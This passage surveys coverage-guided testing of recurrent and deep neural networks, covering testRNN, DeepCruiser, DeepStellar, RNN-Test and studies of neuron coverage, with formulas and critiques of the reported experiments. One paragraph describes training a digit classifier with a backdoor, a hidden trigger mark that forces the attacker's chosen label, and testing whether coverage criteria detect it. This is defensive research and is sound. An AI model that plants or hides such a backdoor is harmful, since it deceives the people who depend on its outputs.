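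The 2021 version also adds a faster, gradient-based search for SS coverage, which lets the user relax the rule that only one condition neuron may change. A simple new engine makes random changes to known images without aiming for coverage, so users can run a basic version of the comparison that the 2018 experiments lacked. The tutorial's installation instructions require Python 3.7, which the Python developers stopped supporting in 2023.

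## How does testRNN measure coverage of an LSTM network?

testRNN checks how strongly a recurrent network's memory reacts at each step of a sequence, and how many different courses the memory takes over several steps. It works on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the most widely used kind of recurrent network when Wei Huang and his co-authors built the tool. They describe it in two papers. The first is the short 2019 tool paper. In the second, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, redefine the criteria and report most of the experiments. A journal accepted that paper in 2021.

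### The LSTM cell

A recurrent layer applies the same small network, called a *cell*, at every step of a sequence. When it reads a film review, each step is a word. When it reads an MNIST digit, each step is one row of pixels, so an image takes 28 steps. At step t the cell receives the new input x_t and two vectors from the step before. One is the *cell state* c, which serves as long-term memory. The other is the *hidden state* h, which is the cell's latest output and serves as short-term memory. The cell then computes

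$$\begin{aligned}
f_t&=\sigma(W_f x_t+U_f h_{t-1}+b_f)\\
i_t&=\sigma(W_i x_t+U_i h_{t-1}+b_i)\\
o_t&=\sigma(W_o x_t+U_o h_{t-1}+b_o)\\
g_t&=\tanh(W_g x_t+U_g h_{t-1}+b_g)\\
c_t&=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t\\
h_t&=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Training sets the weights W and U and the biases b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component.

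The vectors f, i and o are *gates*. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the new information g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes to the hidden state. Suppose one component of the memory is 0.8, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.5 and the new information is −0.6. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state is about 0.2.

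Coverage criteria for feedforward networks have no good way to handle an LSTM's time steps. A tester could *unroll* the network, treating each step as another layer. But as Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepCruiser*, inputs of different lengths then produce networks with different numbers of layers, so it is unclear what total the coverage figure is a share of. A tester could instead treat each component of the hidden state as a neuron and ignore the steps. A component active only at the start of a sequence then counts the same as one active only at the end, although the difference may determine the network's output.

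### What testRNN extracts from the cell

A hidden state can have hundreds of components, so testRNN condenses it. In the tool paper, Huang and colleagues add up the positive and the negative components separately:

$$\xi_t^+=\sum_{h_t(i)>0}h_t(i),\qquad \xi_t^-=\sum_{h_t(i)<0}h_t(i)$$

The change from one step to the next is

$$\Delta\xi_t=|\xi_t^+-\xi_{t-1}^+|+|\xi_t^--\xi_{t-1}^-|$$

If a hidden state of (0.1, −0.4, 0.2) is followed by (0.5, −0.2, 0.3), the positive sum goes from 0.3 to 0.8 and the negative sum from −0.4 to −0.2, so the change is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

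Δξ never exceeds the total change in the individual components, but it can be zero even when they change, because it is computed from sums. For example, if the first state had instead become (0.2, −0.4, 0.1), two components would have swapped values and Δξ would be zero.

The third quantity is the average of the forget gate's components:

$$R_t(f,x)=\frac{1}{|f_{x,t}|}\sum_i f_{x,t}(i)$$

The tool paper calls this the *forget rate*, which is confusing because a high value means that the cell keeps most of its memory. The journal paper calls it the *remember rate*.

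### Three criteria under two sets of names

Each criterion has a counterpart in the other paper.

| Tool paper | Journal paper | What a test must do to cover an item |
|---|---|---|
| Cell coverage | Stepwise coverage | Make the hidden state change by more than a threshold at a given step |
| Gate coverage | Boundary coverage | Push the average forget gate past a threshold at a given step |
| Sequence coverage | Temporal coverage | Make the hidden state follow a given pattern over a range of steps |

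For cell and gate coverage, the list has one item per step, so an MNIST network has 28 items for each. If the cell coverage threshold were 0.6, the example above would cover its step, since 0.7 is greater than 0.6.

The journal paper changes the details. It rescales values using the training data, so that a threshold means roughly the same thing on different networks. For example, a stepwise threshold of 0.6 is 60% of the way from the smallest to the largest change seen in training. Boundary coverage is defined for both low and high values of any gate or state, but the experiments use only a high threshold of 0.8 on the forget gate. DeepGauge's boundary criterion requires a neuron to leave the range seen in training, while testRNN's requires only a value in the top fifth of that range, though it requires one at every step.

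The journal paper also merges the two sums into one number, |ξ⁺ + ξ⁻|, for temporal coverage. This loses more information because strong positive and strong negative components cancel out.

Huang and colleagues rank temporal coverage above boundary and stepwise coverage, meaning that full temporal coverage would guarantee full coverage on the other two, but only under "ideal parameter settings". The guarantee can't hold for the settings they tested, because temporal coverage there tracks the hidden state and boundary coverage tracks the forget gate.

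### Turning a sequence into symbols

Temporal coverage needs a finite list of patterns, but the hidden state can follow infinitely many curves. testRNN therefore divides the range of values into a few bands and gives each band a letter. Suppose that the rescaled values over six steps are

$$-1.2,\quad -0.8,\quad 0.3,\quad 1.1,\quad 0.9,\quad -0.2$$

With two symbols, a for values below zero and b for values above, the pattern is aabbba.

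Two symbols over six steps give 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Over all 28 rows of an MNIST image, they give 2²⁸, or about 268 million. Each test produces only one pattern, so full coverage would take at least that many tests. testRNN therefore lets the user pick a short range of steps.

The journal paper limits the growth by averaging first, using an existing time-series method called symbolic aggregate approximation. This method divides the curve into equal segments and replaces each segment with its average. Dividing the six values above into three segments gives averages of −1.0, 0.7 and 0.35. With three symbols and cutoffs at −0.43 and 0.43, which split a normal distribution into equal thirds, the pattern becomes acb.

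The experiments use five segments and three symbols, which gives 3⁵ = 243 patterns however long the sequence is, but longer sequences are represented less precisely. In film reviews of about 100 words, each symbol stands for the average over about 20 words and doesn't show where among them the memory changed.

### Generating tests, and whether to aim for coverage

testRNN makes new tests by altering known inputs. For images, the tool paper's version moves the pixels along the network's gradient, with a random step size and a random number of steps, so one image can yield many variants. The journal version adds random noise instead.

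Words can't change by a small amount, so testRNN alters text by replacing a word with a synonym, inserting a word, swapping two words or deleting one. It then uses a distance-based oracle, like the one described earlier, to determine whether a change of label counts as an error. Deleting "not" from a review can reverse its meaning, although Huang and colleagues assume that all four operations preserve meaning.

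The tool paper's generator doesn't target uncovered items because Huang and colleagues want to avoid "gaming against criteria". They cite a recommendation by John Chilenski and Steven Miller, who examined the use of MC/DC in software testing in 1994.

For example, suppose engineers write tests for ordinary software from its requirements, and the tests exercise 95% of the program's conditions. The figure is informative because nobody wrote the tests to reach it, and the missing 5% may point to a forgotten requirement or unnecessary code. If a tool then generates inputs just to reach the remaining conditions, the figure rises to 100%, but nobody has learned why the original tests missed them.

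DeepConcolic does what this argument warns against, so its coverage figure mainly reflects how well its solver works. The defence of DeepConcolic is that rare internal states may contain errors that undirected tests would take too long to find. This can be true even if the coverage figure is poor evidence of thoroughness.

Even in the tool paper, coverage has some effect on the tests. A user can tell testRNN to stop at a chosen coverage level, or to keep only the tests needed to reach the coverage achieved.

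The journal version then adds a generator that does use the criteria as targets, without discussing the earlier objection. It starts with random mutation. When coverage stalls, it takes an uncovered item and the test closest to covering it, and runs a *genetic algorithm*:

1. Make several random mutations of each current test.
2. Measure how far each result is from covering the item.
3. Keep the best few and repeat, until one covers the item or the attempts run out.

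For boundary and stepwise coverage, the distance is the threshold minus the value reached. For temporal coverage, it is the sum of how far each segment falls outside its target band. To turn the pattern acb above into bcb, the first segment would have to rise from −1.0 to −0.43, so the distance is 0.57. Genetic algorithms normally also combine two parents, but testRNN skips this because splicing two reviews together may produce nonsense.

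testRNN's generator searches for inputs rather than solving for them as DeepConcolic does, which is less precise but also less demanding. DeepConcolic's linear programs would not work on an LSTM, because an LSTM multiplies gates by memory and passes the results through curved functions.

### The MNIST demonstration

The tool paper demonstrates testRNN on a digit classifier that has two LSTM layers and two ordinary layers and is 98.7% accurate on the test set. Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 tests and measured coverage of the second LSTM layer, with thresholds of 6 for cell coverage and 0.85 for gate coverage. For sequence coverage, they used two symbols over steps 19 to 24, which gives 64 patterns. They report the coverage results only as curves. They also plot the number of adversarial examples against the distance the oracle allows, and suggest comparing networks by the area under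 this curve.

In their 2021 tutorial, Berthier and colleagues report a later run on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, which generated 10,000 tests in less than ten minutes. The first 1,000 tests brought neuron coverage to 100%, but stepwise coverage only to 14%, boundary coverage to 10% and temporal coverage to 79%. After all 10,000, stepwise coverage was 43%, boundary coverage 71% and temporal coverage 98%. The tutorial introduces the run as an example of the genetic algorithm, but the command it prints selects random mutation.

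The run found 1,606 adversarial examples from 51 different starting images, or about 31 per image. Counting the starting images helps avoid mistaking one weak spot for many, and the journal paper reports this count in two of its experiments.

### The journal paper's experiments

Huang and colleagues concede that a coverage criterion need not be strongly correlated with adversarial examples. They think a tester should look for varied errors on realistic inputs, because fixing those errors improves reliability in use the most. They also think gradient-based attacks tend to find the same kind of error repeatedly.

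They tested four networks:

- the MNIST classifier from the tool paper;
- a classifier of film reviews from the IMDB website as positive or negative, 86.2% accurate;
- a network that predicts how readily a molecule dissolves in fat (lipophilicity), with an average test error (root mean square) of 0.63;
- a classifier of human actions in video, which has 101 classes and is 88.6% accurate.

The molecule network has the best oracle because testRNN's changes to its input can't change the correct answer. The input is a string that describes a molecule atom by atom, and testRNN replaces it with another valid string for the same molecule. But this network outputs a number rather than a label, and the paper doesn't specify how far two predictions must differ to count as an error.

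#### Does aiming for coverage find more errors?

The most useful experiment compares random mutation with the genetic algorithm. Both methods used the same number of tests from 200 starting inputs, which provides the baseline that DeepConcolic's experiments lacked. The figures are averages over five runs, with random mutation first and the genetic algorithm second.

| Network | Tests | Adversarial examples | Starting inputs affected | Stepwise coverage | Temporal coverage |
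|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 226 → 244 | 18 → 32 | 52% → 100% | 66% → 79% |
| Reviews | 10,000 | 308 → 367 | 88 → 97 | 40% → 58% | 77% → 82% |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 812 → 834 | 190 → 194 | 100% → 100% | 91% → 95% |
| Video | 10,000 | 3,613 → 4,201 | 112 → 156 | 90% → 100% | 31% → 66% |

Testing aimed at coverage found more adversarial examples on every network, but only 3% to 19% more. On the digits, stepwise coverage almost doubled while the number of adversarial examples rose by 8%. The number of affected starting inputs rose more, from 18 to 32, which fits the idea that aiming for coverage finds more varied errors.

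Part of the gain may come from larger changes to the inputs. The average change used to make an adversarial example rose from 1.18 to 1.50 on the digits and from 1.03 to 1.25 on the videos. On the reviews it fell from 0.136 to 0.103, so the 19% gain there is the best evidence for the criteria. The paper doesn't report the spread across the five runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

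The oracle is supposed to reject any digit image more than 0.01 from its original, yet the average adversarial digit is more than 100 times that distance away. The two figures are probably on different scales, but the paper doesn't explain them.

#### Do the criteria respond to variety?

Huang and colleagues also generated 5,000 tests from images of one digit and 5,000 from images of all ten. Boundary coverage rose from 10% to 95%, stepwise coverage from 43% to 86% and temporal coverage from 38% to 79%. Neuron coverage was already 93% with one digit. Unlike the similar experiment on SS coverage, this one kept the number of tests fixed, which makes it better evidence.

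They conclude that the older criteria are less sensitive to variety. The results clearly support this for neuron coverage, but DeepGauge's boundary coverage also rose on the digits, from 41% to 77%. The new criteria have a clearer advantage on the reviews, where going from one class to two raised temporal coverage from 24% to 64% while DeepGauge's boundary coverage stayed at 1%.

Another comparison tests whether a suite that satisfies the old criteria also satisfies the new ones. A minimal suite with 100% neuron coverage of the digit network reached only 10% boundary, 0% stepwise and 10% temporal coverage. But neuron coverage is so easy to satisfy that a minimal suite contains few tests, and each test can add only one temporal pattern. A minimal suite for DeepGauge's multisection coverage, which is much harder to satisfy, reached 44% temporal coverage. The comparison would need suites of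 equal size to show that the new criteria direct testing towards different behaviour.

#### Comparing networks and detecting backdoors

For each task, Huang and colleagues trained a second network and compared the two networks' adversarial shares. The molecule networks had shares of 37.1% and 1.0%, although both reached 100% stepwise coverage and 95% temporal coverage. The two convolutional networks in the MC/DC work could likewise be told apart by adversarial share but not by coverage.

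They also trained a digit classifier with a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a small mark appears in the image. Adding marked images to the training images of zeros raised stepwise coverage from 18% to 25%, and doing the same for sixes and nines raised it from 18% to 21%. Adding clean test images did not raise coverage, and in a network without a backdoor, marked images had no more effect than clean ones.

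The effect is small. These percentages match whole steps out of 28, so the marked images covered two new steps for zeros and one for sixes and nines. A tester would also need marked images, and anyone who has them can find the backdoor by looking at the labels. Huang and colleagues claim only that the criteria are sensitive to backdoor inputs and that proper detection would need more refined criteria.

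#### Comparison with gradient attacks

To measure variety within a set of adversarial examples, the journal paper compares the directions in which they depart from their starting input x₀:

$$\text{Diversity}(T)=-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}\frac{\langle x_i-x_0,\;x_j-x_0\rangle}{\|x_i-x_0\|\,\|x_j-x_0\|}$$

If every change points in the same direction, the score is −1. The paper gives the range as −1 to 1, but the score can't exceed zero because the double sum is the squared length of a single vector.

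For two starting digits, testRNN scored −0.277 and −0.289 for variety, and a gradient attack scored −0.598 and −0.556. testRNN's changes were also less than half as large. Its advantage in variety was to be expected, because random changes to an image with hundreds of pixels point in unrelated directions. A generator that adds noise will therefore score well whether or not it aims for coverage. The experiment also doesn't compare how long each method took to find its examples.

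#### Reading the coverage counts

Both papers also count how often the tests cover each step, and use these counts to explain what a network does. For the digit images, the memory reacts little to the blank top rows, reacts strongly to the rows that contain the digit, and reacts little again near the end. Huang and colleagues infer that the top half of an image is usually enough to classify it. They could have checked this by blanking out the bottom half and measuring accuracy. For the reviews, the counts show no fixed pattern, presumably because an informative word can appear anywhere.

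### DeepCruiser's map of states

DeepCruiser, from researchers at Nanyang Technological University, Harbin Institute of Technology and Kyushu University, predates testRNN. It treats the network as a machine that moves between a limited number of states. Du and colleagues build the machine in three steps:

1. Run training data through the network and record its state vector at every step.
2. Reduce each vector to the few dimensions in which the vectors vary most.
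3. Cut each dimension into equal intervals, so that the space becomes a grid, and record which cells of the grid the network visits and how it moves between them.

They also record how often each move follows a given kind of input, which makes the model a *Markov decision process*. *Basic state coverage* is the share of the cells visited in training that the tests also visit:

$$\text{BSCov}(T,M)=\frac{|\hat S_T\cap\hat S_M|}{|\hat S_M|}$$

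*Basic transition coverage* is the share of moves between cells in the training data that the tests also make. If training data visits cells A, B, C and D and makes the moves A→B, B→C and C→D, a test that goes from A to B and then to a new cell E scores 2/4 on states and 1/3 on moves. *k-step state boundary coverage* counts E if it is within k intervals of a cell visited in training. Two more criteria measure how many kinds of input the tests try in each state, and one of them also weights the moves that follow by their frequency in training.

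The grid handles sequences of any length and captures whole moves between states, which testRNN's sums can miss. But the experiments reduced each state vector from 2,048 dimensions to three, which discards most of its detail. testRNN's developers object that nobody knows how faithful such a model is to the real network.

Du and colleagues tested DeepSpeech, an open-source system that turns speech into text. They took 100 clips and altered them in ways that a listener should be able to ignore, such as adding noise or changing the pitch, speed or volume. An altered clip failed if the share of wrong words in its transcript exceeded a limit. In 12 hours, DeepCruiser raised basic state coverage as follows:

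| Intervals per dimension | Cells visited in training | Coverage at start | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

They conclude that the tool works better with a finer grid, because coverage rose by 416% on the finest grid and by 66% on the coarsest. Most of that difference arises because coverage started lower on the finest grid. In percentage points, coverage rose by 23 on the finest grid and 17 on the coarsest.

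To link coverage to errors, they made 10,000 random variants of 100 clips that DeepSpeech had transcribed perfectly. The more wrong words a variant produced, the fewer cells it tended to share with its original. They call this a strong correlation, but give no coefficient. Heavier distortion would be enough to explain it, since it changes both the internal states and the transcript. The experiment doesn't compare high-coverage test suites with low-coverage ones, or guided search with unguided search, and they leave the other four criteria for future work.

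#### testRNN against DeepStellar

DeepCruiser's developers followed it with DeepStellar in 2019. According to the survey by Guo and colleagues, DeepStellar keeps the state, boundary and transition criteria and adds weighted versions. testRNN's developers compared the two tools on MNIST, with 100,000 tests each from 100 starting images.

DeepStellar found 1,588 adversarial examples when guided by state coverage and 1,661 when guided by transition coverage. testRNN found 1,778 by random mutation and 1,830 with its genetic algorithm. Random mutation thus found more than either version of DeepStellar, even though it targets no coverage criterion. The genetic algorithm raised boundary coverage from 57%, stepwise coverage from 67% and temporal coverage from 70%, all to 100%, but found only 3% more adversarial examples than random mutation.

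testRNN's suites also scored well on DeepStellar's criteria, with 78% basic state coverage, whereas DeepStellar's suites reached at most 24% on any of testRNN's. Huang and colleagues take this as support for their stricter criteria. But they had first trimmed each suite to the tests that its own criteria needed. The effect of trimming is visible in DeepStellar's temporal coverage, which was at most 20%, although the 100 starting images alone had reached 24%.

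### RNN-Test's state coverage

Both tools were built mainly for tasks where an input has one correct answer or transcript. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), led by Jianmin Guo at Tsinghua University, concentrates on networks that produce sequences, such as language models, where it is less clear what counts as an error. The team found neuron coverage useless on one language model. They treated each cell's output as one neuron, so the model's two layers and ten steps gave 20 neurons, and at most four inputs covered them all.

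Their *hidden state coverage* counts a component of the hidden state as covered when it is the largest in its vector, since the largest component probably has the most influence on the prediction. In the example used for testRNN, the third component is the largest in (0.1, −0.4, 0.2) and the first is the largest in (0.5, −0.2, 0.3), so this input covers two of the six items. The criterion is close to DeepGauge's top-k coverage with k = 1, applied at each step. Their formula is

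$$HS\_C=\frac{|\{e\mid e\in h,\ h\in H,\ e=\max(h)\}|}{|H|}$$

where H holds the hidden states for every step, layer and input. Taken literally, this always gives the same figure, because barring ties every vector has exactly one largest component. The program presumably counts each position once across all inputs, since the paper reports that coverage depends on how many inputs there are.

*Cell state coverage* divides the values of tanh(c) into five sections and measures the share of components that reach each section. Unlike temporal coverage, neither criterion considers the order of events over several steps.

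Unlike the first version of testRNN, RNN-Test uses coverage as a target. It changes the input along the gradient to increase

$$\sum_{l}\big(h_{t-1}^{l}+c_t^{l}-h_t^{l}\big)+\sum_k e_k$$

In a working cell, the new output usually rises with the previous output and the memory. The first sum works against this pattern to disturb the network. The second sum raises components e_k that are close to being covered. For text, the program then picks the real word or character nearest to the altered one.

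In tests on 20 speech clips, RNN-Test degraded DeepSpeech's transcript every time, while a gradient attack did so 90% of the time and random noise about 41%. On the language model, RNN-Test raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 150 to 285 with hidden state coverage and to 277 with cell state coverage. The gradient attack raised it to 240 and random word replacement to 230.

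The coverage term seems to contribute little to the attack's success. Used alone on DeepSpeech, hidden state coverage succeeded on 40% of clips, no better than random noise, and cell state coverage succeeded on 55%. Adding either to the gradient attack left its success rate at 90%. Both new criteria did better than neuron coverage, which succeeded on 10% of clips.

Guo and colleagues also claim a large advantage over testRNN on MNIST. RNN-Test fooled a digit classifier on 279 or 348 of 500 images, depending on the criterion, while testRNN's developers had reported 26 and 63 adversarial examples among 2,000 tests. These numbers aren't comparable because they come from different networks, and RNN-Test made one final test per image after a directed search, whereas testRNN counted every mutation it tried. The testRNN figures also come from an early draft, and the accepted version reports 226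 and 244 among 10,000 tests.

Guo and colleagues found weakly positive or even negative correlations between higher coverage and better results on their three sequence networks, though the paper doesn't give the figures. Different methods reached almost the same coverage from the same number of inputs, usually within 5%, regardless of how much damage they did. Guo and colleagues still recommend using coverage to guide the search, because it led to different changes from the gradient attack's, but they advise against judging a testing method by the coverage it reaches.

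## Does raising neuron coverage find more defects?

Two papers, from 2019 and 2020, examined this question directly, and neither found a reliable link between coverage and the number of errors that tests expose. Coverage can be used in two ways, and it could work for one but not the other. If a tester uses it to judge existing test suites, the suites with higher coverage should tend to expose more errors. If a program uses it as a target for generating tests, the program should find more errors with the target than without it.

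### Adversarial examples in every region

A coverage criterion divides the possible inputs into regions, and testers try to test as many regions as possible. In ordinary software, they hope that a program handles all the inputs in a region similarly, so that one test can represent the rest. They also hope that different regions contain different faults, so that testing more regions exposes more faults. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that neural networks differ too much from programs for this approach to work.

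Their short paper reports a preliminary exploration that found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs, such as ordinary photographs, were very sparse in it. A later paper from the same group, *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), concludes that the presence of adversarial examples throughout the space invalidates the usual reasoning behind coverage. A region that contains both correctly classified images and adversarial ones is not uniform, so passing one test there is little evidence that the network handles the rest of the region correctly.

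The first result may also explain the errors that coverage tools had found. Suppose every region that a criterion defines contains adversarial examples. An attack may then find 100 errors whether its 100 starting images come from 100 different regions or from one, so the extra coverage may expose no more errors. If a tool combines an effective attack with a coverage target, its developers may credit the target with errors that the attack would have found anyway. Li and colleagues consider this the more likely explanation for the fault detection reported in earlier work.

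Some of the earlier results fit this explanation. For example, the gradient search in the MC/DC work began with an image altered by a standard attack, and DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term than without it. But even if every region contains adversarial examples, they could be much easier to reach in some regions than in others, and a criterion that directed the search to those regions would then help. Only a comparison with an equally strong search that ignores coverage can settle this, and most of the original experiments did not include one.

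*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises the argument that coverage criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for misclassified natural ones. A network that is 98% accurate mislabels about 200 of 10,000 natural test images, and these errors can occupy only a tiny fraction of the possible activation patterns. A tester who tries to reach more patterns will mostly reach ones that no natural image produces.

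Li and colleagues also found no correlation between the structural coverage of sets of natural inputs and the number of misclassified inputs in each set. This comparison is more relevant to testers because it counts errors the network makes on ordinary data. However, it can miss a weak relationship. If the sets were random samples of 1,000 images and the network were 98% accurate, most sets would contain between 11 and 29 errors, and much of that variation would be due to chance.

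*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) claims to "clearly falsify" these initial experiments. Its method compares which combinations of input values occur in different sets of natural data, without looking inside the network. The paper argues that this amounts to covering the input layer and is therefore a valid rebuttal. Its results may show that coverage of the data is useful, but Li and colleagues were writing about networks' internal structure, and a result about input values can't show that covering hidden neurons finds errors.

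### Adding neuron coverage to an attack

The larger study is by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*. Instead of building another test generator, they added a coverage term to two existing attacks, so that the same attack could run with or without it. One was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change δ to an image x that alters its label. With the new term, the attack solves

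$$\min_{\delta}\ \ \alpha\,L(h(x+\delta),y)+\|\delta\|_\infty+\lambda\sum_{l}\text{div}\big(\text{out}_l(x+\delta),\,U\big)$$

while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. Here h is the network and y the correct label. The first term steers the image towards a wrong label, and the second keeps the largest pixel change small. The last term is the *regulariser*, an extra penalty. It measures how far the outputs of each layer l are from U, a distribution in which all neurons are equally active. The weight λ sets how much this matters.

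The measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If p₁, …, pₙ are the shares of a layer's total activity that come from its n neurons, the divergence from equal shares is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\ln(n\,p_i)$$

A layer of four neurons with shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 has a divergence of about 0.75. The divergence drops to about 0.11 with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and to zero with equal shares. Minimising the penalty therefore makes the less active neurons more active, which should raise neuron coverage.

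The second attack was *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which increases the network's error as much as it can without changing any pixel by more than a limit ε. Harel-Canada and colleagues used limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, weights λ from 0 to 100,000, and different target layers. They ran the attacks on eight networks:

| Network | Task | Neurons | Coverage of original images | Average relative increase |
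|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet5 | MNIST digits | 478 | 61.2% | 22.6% |
| FCNet10 | MNIST digits | 3,206 | 16.8% | 54.7% |
| Conv1DNet | MNIST digits | 35,410 | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| Conv2DNet | MNIST digits | 15,230 | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 532,490 | 26.9% | 4.3% |
| DenseNet121 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 563,210 | 12.9% | 7.0% |
| DAVE2 | Steering angle | 82,669 | 13.3% | 4.4% |
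| DAVE2-N | Steering angle | 82,669 | 14.7% | 26.8% |

The coverage figures use a threshold of 0.2 on each layer's outputs, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the increase as a percentage of the original figure, so ResNet56's coverage rose only from 26.9% to about 28.0% on average. FCNet10's rose much more, from 16.8% to about 26.0%.

For each combination of settings, the program drew 100 images, balanced across the classes, and altered them. This produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images in total. The suites are all the same size, so the differences between them can't come from some having more tests.

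### Defects, naturalness and impartiality

Harel-Canada and colleagues judged the suites in three ways. One was *defect detection*, the attack's success rate, which equals one minus the network's accuracy on the altered images. The steering networks output an angle instead of a label, so the researchers divided the range into 25 intervals of 2° and counted an answer in the wrong interval as a defect. An error of a fraction of a degree counts if it crosses a boundary between intervals.

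*Naturalness* is measured only for the photographs and driving images, because its two scores don't suit handwritten digits. The *Inception Score* is high when an image classifier assigns a high probability to one class for each image and the set contains many kinds of object. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares the altered images with the originals using features extracted by an image network. A lower FID means more natural images. Researchers normally compute these scores from thousands of images, so scores for suites of 100 are noisy.

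*Output impartiality* measures how evenly the network's predictions spread over the classes. If P_k is the share of predictions for class k and there are C classes, it is

$$-\frac{\sum_k P_k\log P_k}{\log C}$$

(The paper omits the minus sign.) For a network with ten classes, the value is 1 if predictions are spread equally over all ten, 0.30 if they are split equally between two, and 0 if they all fall in one. The idea is that a good suite should make the network produce all of its possible outputs.

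The study correlates each measure with neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, separately for each network and attack. It calls a correlation weak up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7 and strong above that. Each measure has 64 results:

| Measure | Better with coverage | Worse with coverage | No value | Strongly better | Strongly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 23 | 33 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
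| Naturalness | 20 | 44 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Output impartiality | 39 | 21 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude in their abstract that raising neuron coverage exposes fewer defects, makes inputs less natural and biases predictions towards certain classes. Only the claim about naturalness has much support in these correlations.

Correlations between neuron coverage and defects found are split almost evenly between positive and negative if we exclude the weak ones. Nine are 0.3 or higher, and ten are −0.3 or lower. There are 33 negative correlations in total, but some are as weak as −0.04. Averaged over the networks, the correlation is between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold. It is −0.38 for the eighth, the Carlini–Wagner attack with a threshold of zero.

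The correlation between coverage and attack success also varies between networks. On ResNet56, one of the two largest networks, it was between 0.52 and 0.59 in five of eight cases. On FCNet5, it was −0.52 in two cases. These figures are good evidence that coverage doesn't reliably predict attack success, but they don't show that it predicts attack failure.

The evidence on naturalness is more consistent. The correlation with coverage reached −0.87 for the Inception Score on ResNet56 and 0.97 for FID on one of the steering networks, and both mean that images were less natural at higher coverage. In one pair of suites that the paper illustrates, coverage rises from 29% to 33% while FID rises from 0.10 to 2.96. But the paper's claim that coverage "invariably" raises FID is too strong, because eight of the 32 FID correlations are negative. DenseNet121 also has one strongly favourable Inception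 Score correlation, at 0.73.

The claim about bias rests more on a separate experiment with digits than on the correlations, which mostly favour coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that images of 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, and images of 6 activate fewer. They then used their coverage-raising attack to alter 300 correctly classified images, 30 of each digit. Coverage rose by about 40%, and the network labelled 45% of the altered images as 8.

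This makes sense, since turning inputs into 8s is an easy way for the search to activate more neurons. But the paper doesn't report how often the same attack produced an 8 without the coverage term. The reported impartiality score of 0.26 is also impossible under the formula, which gives at least 0.30 when one class has 45% of the predictions.

### Separating coverage from everything else

For each network and attack, the correlations pool suites made with different weights, target layers and limits on the change. These settings can affect both coverage and attack success.

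Suppose that under a small limit, adding the coverage term raises coverage from 20% to 24% and lowers attack success from 50% to 40%. Under a larger limit, it raises coverage from 30% to 34% and lowers success from 90% to 80%. The term lowers success by ten points in both cases, yet the correlation between coverage and success across the four suites is about 0.81. The correlation can also be negative when the term raises success, so the sign of a pooled correlation doesn't show whether adding the term helps or hurts.

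The success rate at each weight λ is a better measure of how targeting coverage affected the attacks. Without the coverage term, they succeeded on 65% of images on average. The rate fell to 53% at λ = 1 and kept falling with each increase in λ, to 35% at λ = 100,000. Targeting coverage therefore made these attacks less effective.

But we would expect almost any extra demand on an attack to cause some loss. An attack that also had to make images bluer, for example, would have less freedom to change the label. The loss alone therefore doesn't show that coverage is bad for testing. A comparison with a second regulariser, unrelated to coverage, would have shown how much of the loss is specific to coverage.

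The regulariser is also stricter than neuron coverage, because it pushes each image to activate all the neurons in a layer about equally, while neuron coverage allows different images to activate different neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn that a single image with both a vehicle and a stop sign can satisfy a coverage target without testing either in other circumstances. Their own regulariser encourages this kind of image, and an image that shows a bit of everything is likely to look unnatural.

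They partly address this by examining suites from DeepXplore, which activates one neuron at a time, and from DeepTest, a 2018 tool that alters driving images and also uses neuron coverage as a guide. DeepXplore's suites showed no correlation strong enough to support coverage on any of the three measures, and DeepTest's showed one only for output impartiality. Many of the driving images had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles, so the "errors" on them are meaningless. The lack of strong support is therefore not limited to the regulariser, although these tools alter images in ways that cause other problems.

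#### Thresholds and suite size

Changing the activation threshold, above which a neuron counts as active, can reverse the correlation between coverage and attack success, even for the same test suites with the same errors. For FCNet10 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the correlation is −0.67 at a threshold of zero, 0.76 at 0.2, and 0.04 at 0.75.

A threshold of zero also leaves coverage little room to rise in four of the eight networks, where the original images already covered about 95% or more of the neurons. The only strongly negative result for defects, −0.83 on DenseNet121, comes from this threshold. The attacks there raised coverage from 96.46% by at most 0.06% of its value, a change too small to be much use to a tester making a decision.

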